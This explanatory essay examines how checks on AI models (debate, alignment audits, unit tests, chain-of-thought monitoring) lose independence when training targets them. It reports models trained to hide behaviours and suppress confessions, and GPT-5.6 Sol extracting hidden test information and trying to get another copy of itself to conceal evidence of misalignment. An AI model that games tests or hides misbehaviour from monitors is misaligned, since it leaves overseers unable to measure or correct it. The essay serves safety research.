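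Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a related claim that the debate had not covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which they describe as a transfer of the benefit, but the increase was not statistically significant. Combining judges helped more, though other results suggest that this benefit depends on who the judges are, so a larger panel is not necessarily more independent. When a panel's members were alike, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it, and the pattern reversed in diverse panels.

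Debate can also leave people's biases in place. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges who relied mainly on physical evidence in a story were right in 77% of cases, compared with 46% for judges who gave other reasons. But none of the reasons protected judges from the biases under study, so a developer can't identify unbiased judges just by asking them to explain their verdicts.

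Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5, a commercial model from Anthropic, for the debaters without further training. Its general training probably included human preferences, as that of earlier Claude models did, but nobody had rewarded it for winning these debates. The accuracy figures therefore describe help from a model that had not learned to win over its judges, and they could differ for one that had.

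If developers reward debaters for winning, the judge's verdict becomes a training target again. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which training debaters against a weaker AI judge raised accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In another 2026 experiment they cite, training through debate reduced reward hacking compared with standard training on AI feedback. An opponent may make the judge harder to exploit, but a debater may still succeed, particularly when the opponent can't explain the flaw in terms the judge will accept.

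Replacing the human judge with an AI model would make debate cheaper, but results so far are inconsistent. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

### Audits for hidden behaviour

A debate tests one answer at a time, which is a slow way to find a fault that appears only with certain users or topics. An alignment audit examines the whole model for behaviour its developers did not intend. In 2025, Samuel Marks and others tested audits with a game. They trained a model to exploit errors in reward models and to conceal that objective, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams succeeded.

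This is a demanding test of independence, because the model's flaw was a tendency to do what reward models wrongly score highly. The teams had to identify the model's goal rather than rate its answers. In another auditing game, however, access to outputs alone was not enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

A team can play such a game only once, because its members know the answer afterwards. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator so they could repeat the audits. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong or subtly favouring Russia's interests. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

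The investigator could always chat with the model. The table shows how often it succeeded with chat alone and with several additional tools.

| Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with many prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Completing a reply from a forced opening, with many prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
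| Reading transcripts from a separate automated audit | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools worked by taking the model out of its usual role as an assistant. One hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and normal feedback to everyone else. The investigator rarely found this by chatting with the model. When the investigator could have the model write users' messages, the model wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies. With this tool, the investigator found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the models.

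This is promising because users' approval would almost certainly not have revealed the fault, or the one in the chatbot that encouraged only its most susceptible simulated users.

Useful evidence did not always lead to a correct guess. In a model that wrote programs to fit particular test cases, one tool detected internal activity related to the format of programming tests. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the behaviour.

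*AuditBench* also tested what happens when training targets the signs that an auditor looks for. At first, many of the models confessed their hidden behaviours when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues found prompts that drew out confessions, removed the confessions from the answers, and trained the models on the edited answers. In a stronger method, they also trained the models against the original confessions. Confessions became much rarer, but the hidden behaviours remained.

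The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and received the weaker training against confession. It was 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training. For the hardest group, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

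Sheshadri and colleagues deliberately preserved the hidden behaviour by including examples of it in this training. Their result shows that a developer can remove the confession and leave the fault, but not that ordinary attempts to fix a fault usually have this outcome.

The success rate determines how much reassurance a clean audit offers. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden behaviour, and the audit never flags a model without one. If the audit finds 58% of hidden behaviours, a clean result lowers the chance of a hidden behaviour from 10% to 4.5%. If it finds 22%, the chance falls only to 8%. These figures are optimistic, because the investigator in *AuditBench* always made ten guesses and someone would have to check them all.

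Real faults may be easier or harder to find than planted ones. The investigator in these tests, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model with a limited budget, and a stronger one might do better. But narrow training on one behaviour can leave traces that a fault acquired over the whole of training would not. For example, Wen and colleagues found that a method for detecting planted deception failed on their own misleading models.

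### Automatic tests as rewards

A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares its output with the correct one. The result doesn't depend on a person's approval, so a wrong program can't pass by looking convincing. But tests cover only some of the inputs a program will receive. A program meant to sort any list could pass three tests by storing the three sorted lists, and training on those tests would reward it as much as one that can sort any list.

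A capable model may also find ways around further tests that developers keep hidden. METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI models can do, saw this when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. For one task, some of the model's intermediate submissions included code designed to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

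METR was trying to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The evaluation used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model METR had tested in the same way, and the estimate depended heavily on how METR counted the attempts in which it cheated.

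| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, although the model's submissions are the same in every row. A developer who recorded only whether each submission passed would have got the highest estimate. METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it does not consider any of the three estimates robust.

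Even the lowest estimate would be too high if METR missed some of the cheating, because undetected cheating counts as success. It could also be too low, because the model might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. Detecting cheating requires someone to examine how the model got its result, while the test itself checks only whether the model passed.

New tasks alone would not solve the problem, because a model can look for weaknesses in the scoring even on tasks it has never seen, much as a persuasive manner can win approval on new prompts. METR did not establish why the model tended to cheat, and it notes that prompts and task instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. The evaluation therefore shows that automatic scores can mislead, but not that training on automatic tests caused the cheating.

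### Reasoning that graders do not see

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought can reveal a plan to cheat even when the final answer looks fine, so developers use other models to monitor it. Training a model against such a monitor weakens the monitor, because the model can earn the same reward by hiding bad behaviour as by stopping it.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out guidelines for reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders, the models that score responses during training, should not have access to the chain of thought. This keeps the reasoning available as a check while the graders score what the model does. The guideline is a recommendation to developers, so it does not establish that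 every OpenAI training run follows it.

The rule can be hard to follow. OpenAI found that graders had accidentally scored chains of thought during some training of its recent models. It looked for damage to monitoring and became less concerned about these incidents, but it still expects that enough of this training would make monitoring less reliable. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. Brief exposure may therefore do little harm, but developers can look for its effects only if they know it happened.

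METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and attempts to conceal misbehaviour were visible, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. It credited OpenAI's decision not to train against the chain of thought and its extensive monitoring of internal use. If later models showed far fewer faults, METR would consider whether they had learned to avoid detection.

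Some evidence supports this concern. In some of the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR also saw the model reason about the evaluation environment. But fewer visible faults could equally mean that training had worked, and METR does not think a traditional test before release can distinguish the two explanations. Doing so would require deep access to a company's internal systems.

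METR's independence was limited. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post before publication. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result, but it cautions readers against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

Later arrangements give outsiders more access. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026. Depending on the evaluation, these assessors can examine the training data, the monitoring systems and versions of a model from different points in training. Apollo plans to examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt to do so.

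This could help outsiders find out whether a check had influenced training, which they can't tell from the score alone. But OpenAI can ask the assessors to remove confidential information from their reports. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but considers them weaker than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

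### The case for training on a good signal

Keeping a signal out of training may mean giving up a better model. If Liang and colleagues had used ratings given after the outcome only for evaluation, they would have learned that their first chatbot misled customers, but they would still have had to fix it. Training on those ratings gave customers much better results, so withholding them to preserve an independent check would have left the people buying televisions worse off.

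A developer could train on some customers' outcomes and hold back others, but this would test the model only on new cases. If the simulation overrated a product, the held-back ratings would contain the same error. Checking with a different criterion from the one used in training would be a stronger test, provided the two criteria have different weaknesses. For example, the developer could train on whether a product met the stated requirement, then count real returns several months later.

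Developers also can't ignore a serious failure to keep a test independent. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model designed for long tasks. This use exposed failures that pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI suspended access. It then used the failures to build new tests and improve the model's alignment, and added monitoring before restoring limited access.

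Real use worked as a check here because it differed from the earlier tests. Acting on the failures made good results on similar cases weaker evidence, but ignoring them would have left known faults in place. Training GPT-5 on a sycophancy score weakened evidence in the same way.

OpenAI's newer *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a practice with a milder version of this problem: evaluating how well monitors can detect unsafe behaviour, both during training and before deployment. These measurements can warn developers that a monitor is becoming less useful. But if developers also use them to choose training methods, the measurements become less independent, as GPT-6 Astra's tests do when applied to the next model.

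Even a test kept out of the reward becomes less reliable as developers consult it repeatedly. For example, suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and someone submits 100 sheets of random answers and sees only the total score for each. They reverse every answer on the sheets that scored below half, then combine all 100 sheets by taking the majority answer to each question. The combined sheet will score about 60% on this test, even though the person has learned nothing about the subject.

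Each total reveals a little about the answers, and combining the sheets adds these small amounts together. With n questions and k sheets, the expected score is approximately

Φ(√(2k / πn))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution is below z. With 900 sheets, the score rises to about 78%. With 100 sheets and 10,000 questions, it is only about 53%. A longer test therefore lasts longer, as does one whose results developers see less often.

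The combined answer sheet would score about 50% on fresh questions, which would show that its earlier gains were accidental. Real developers don't submit random answers, and many of the changes they keep do improve the model, but they can accumulate accidental gains in the same way without looking at the questions.
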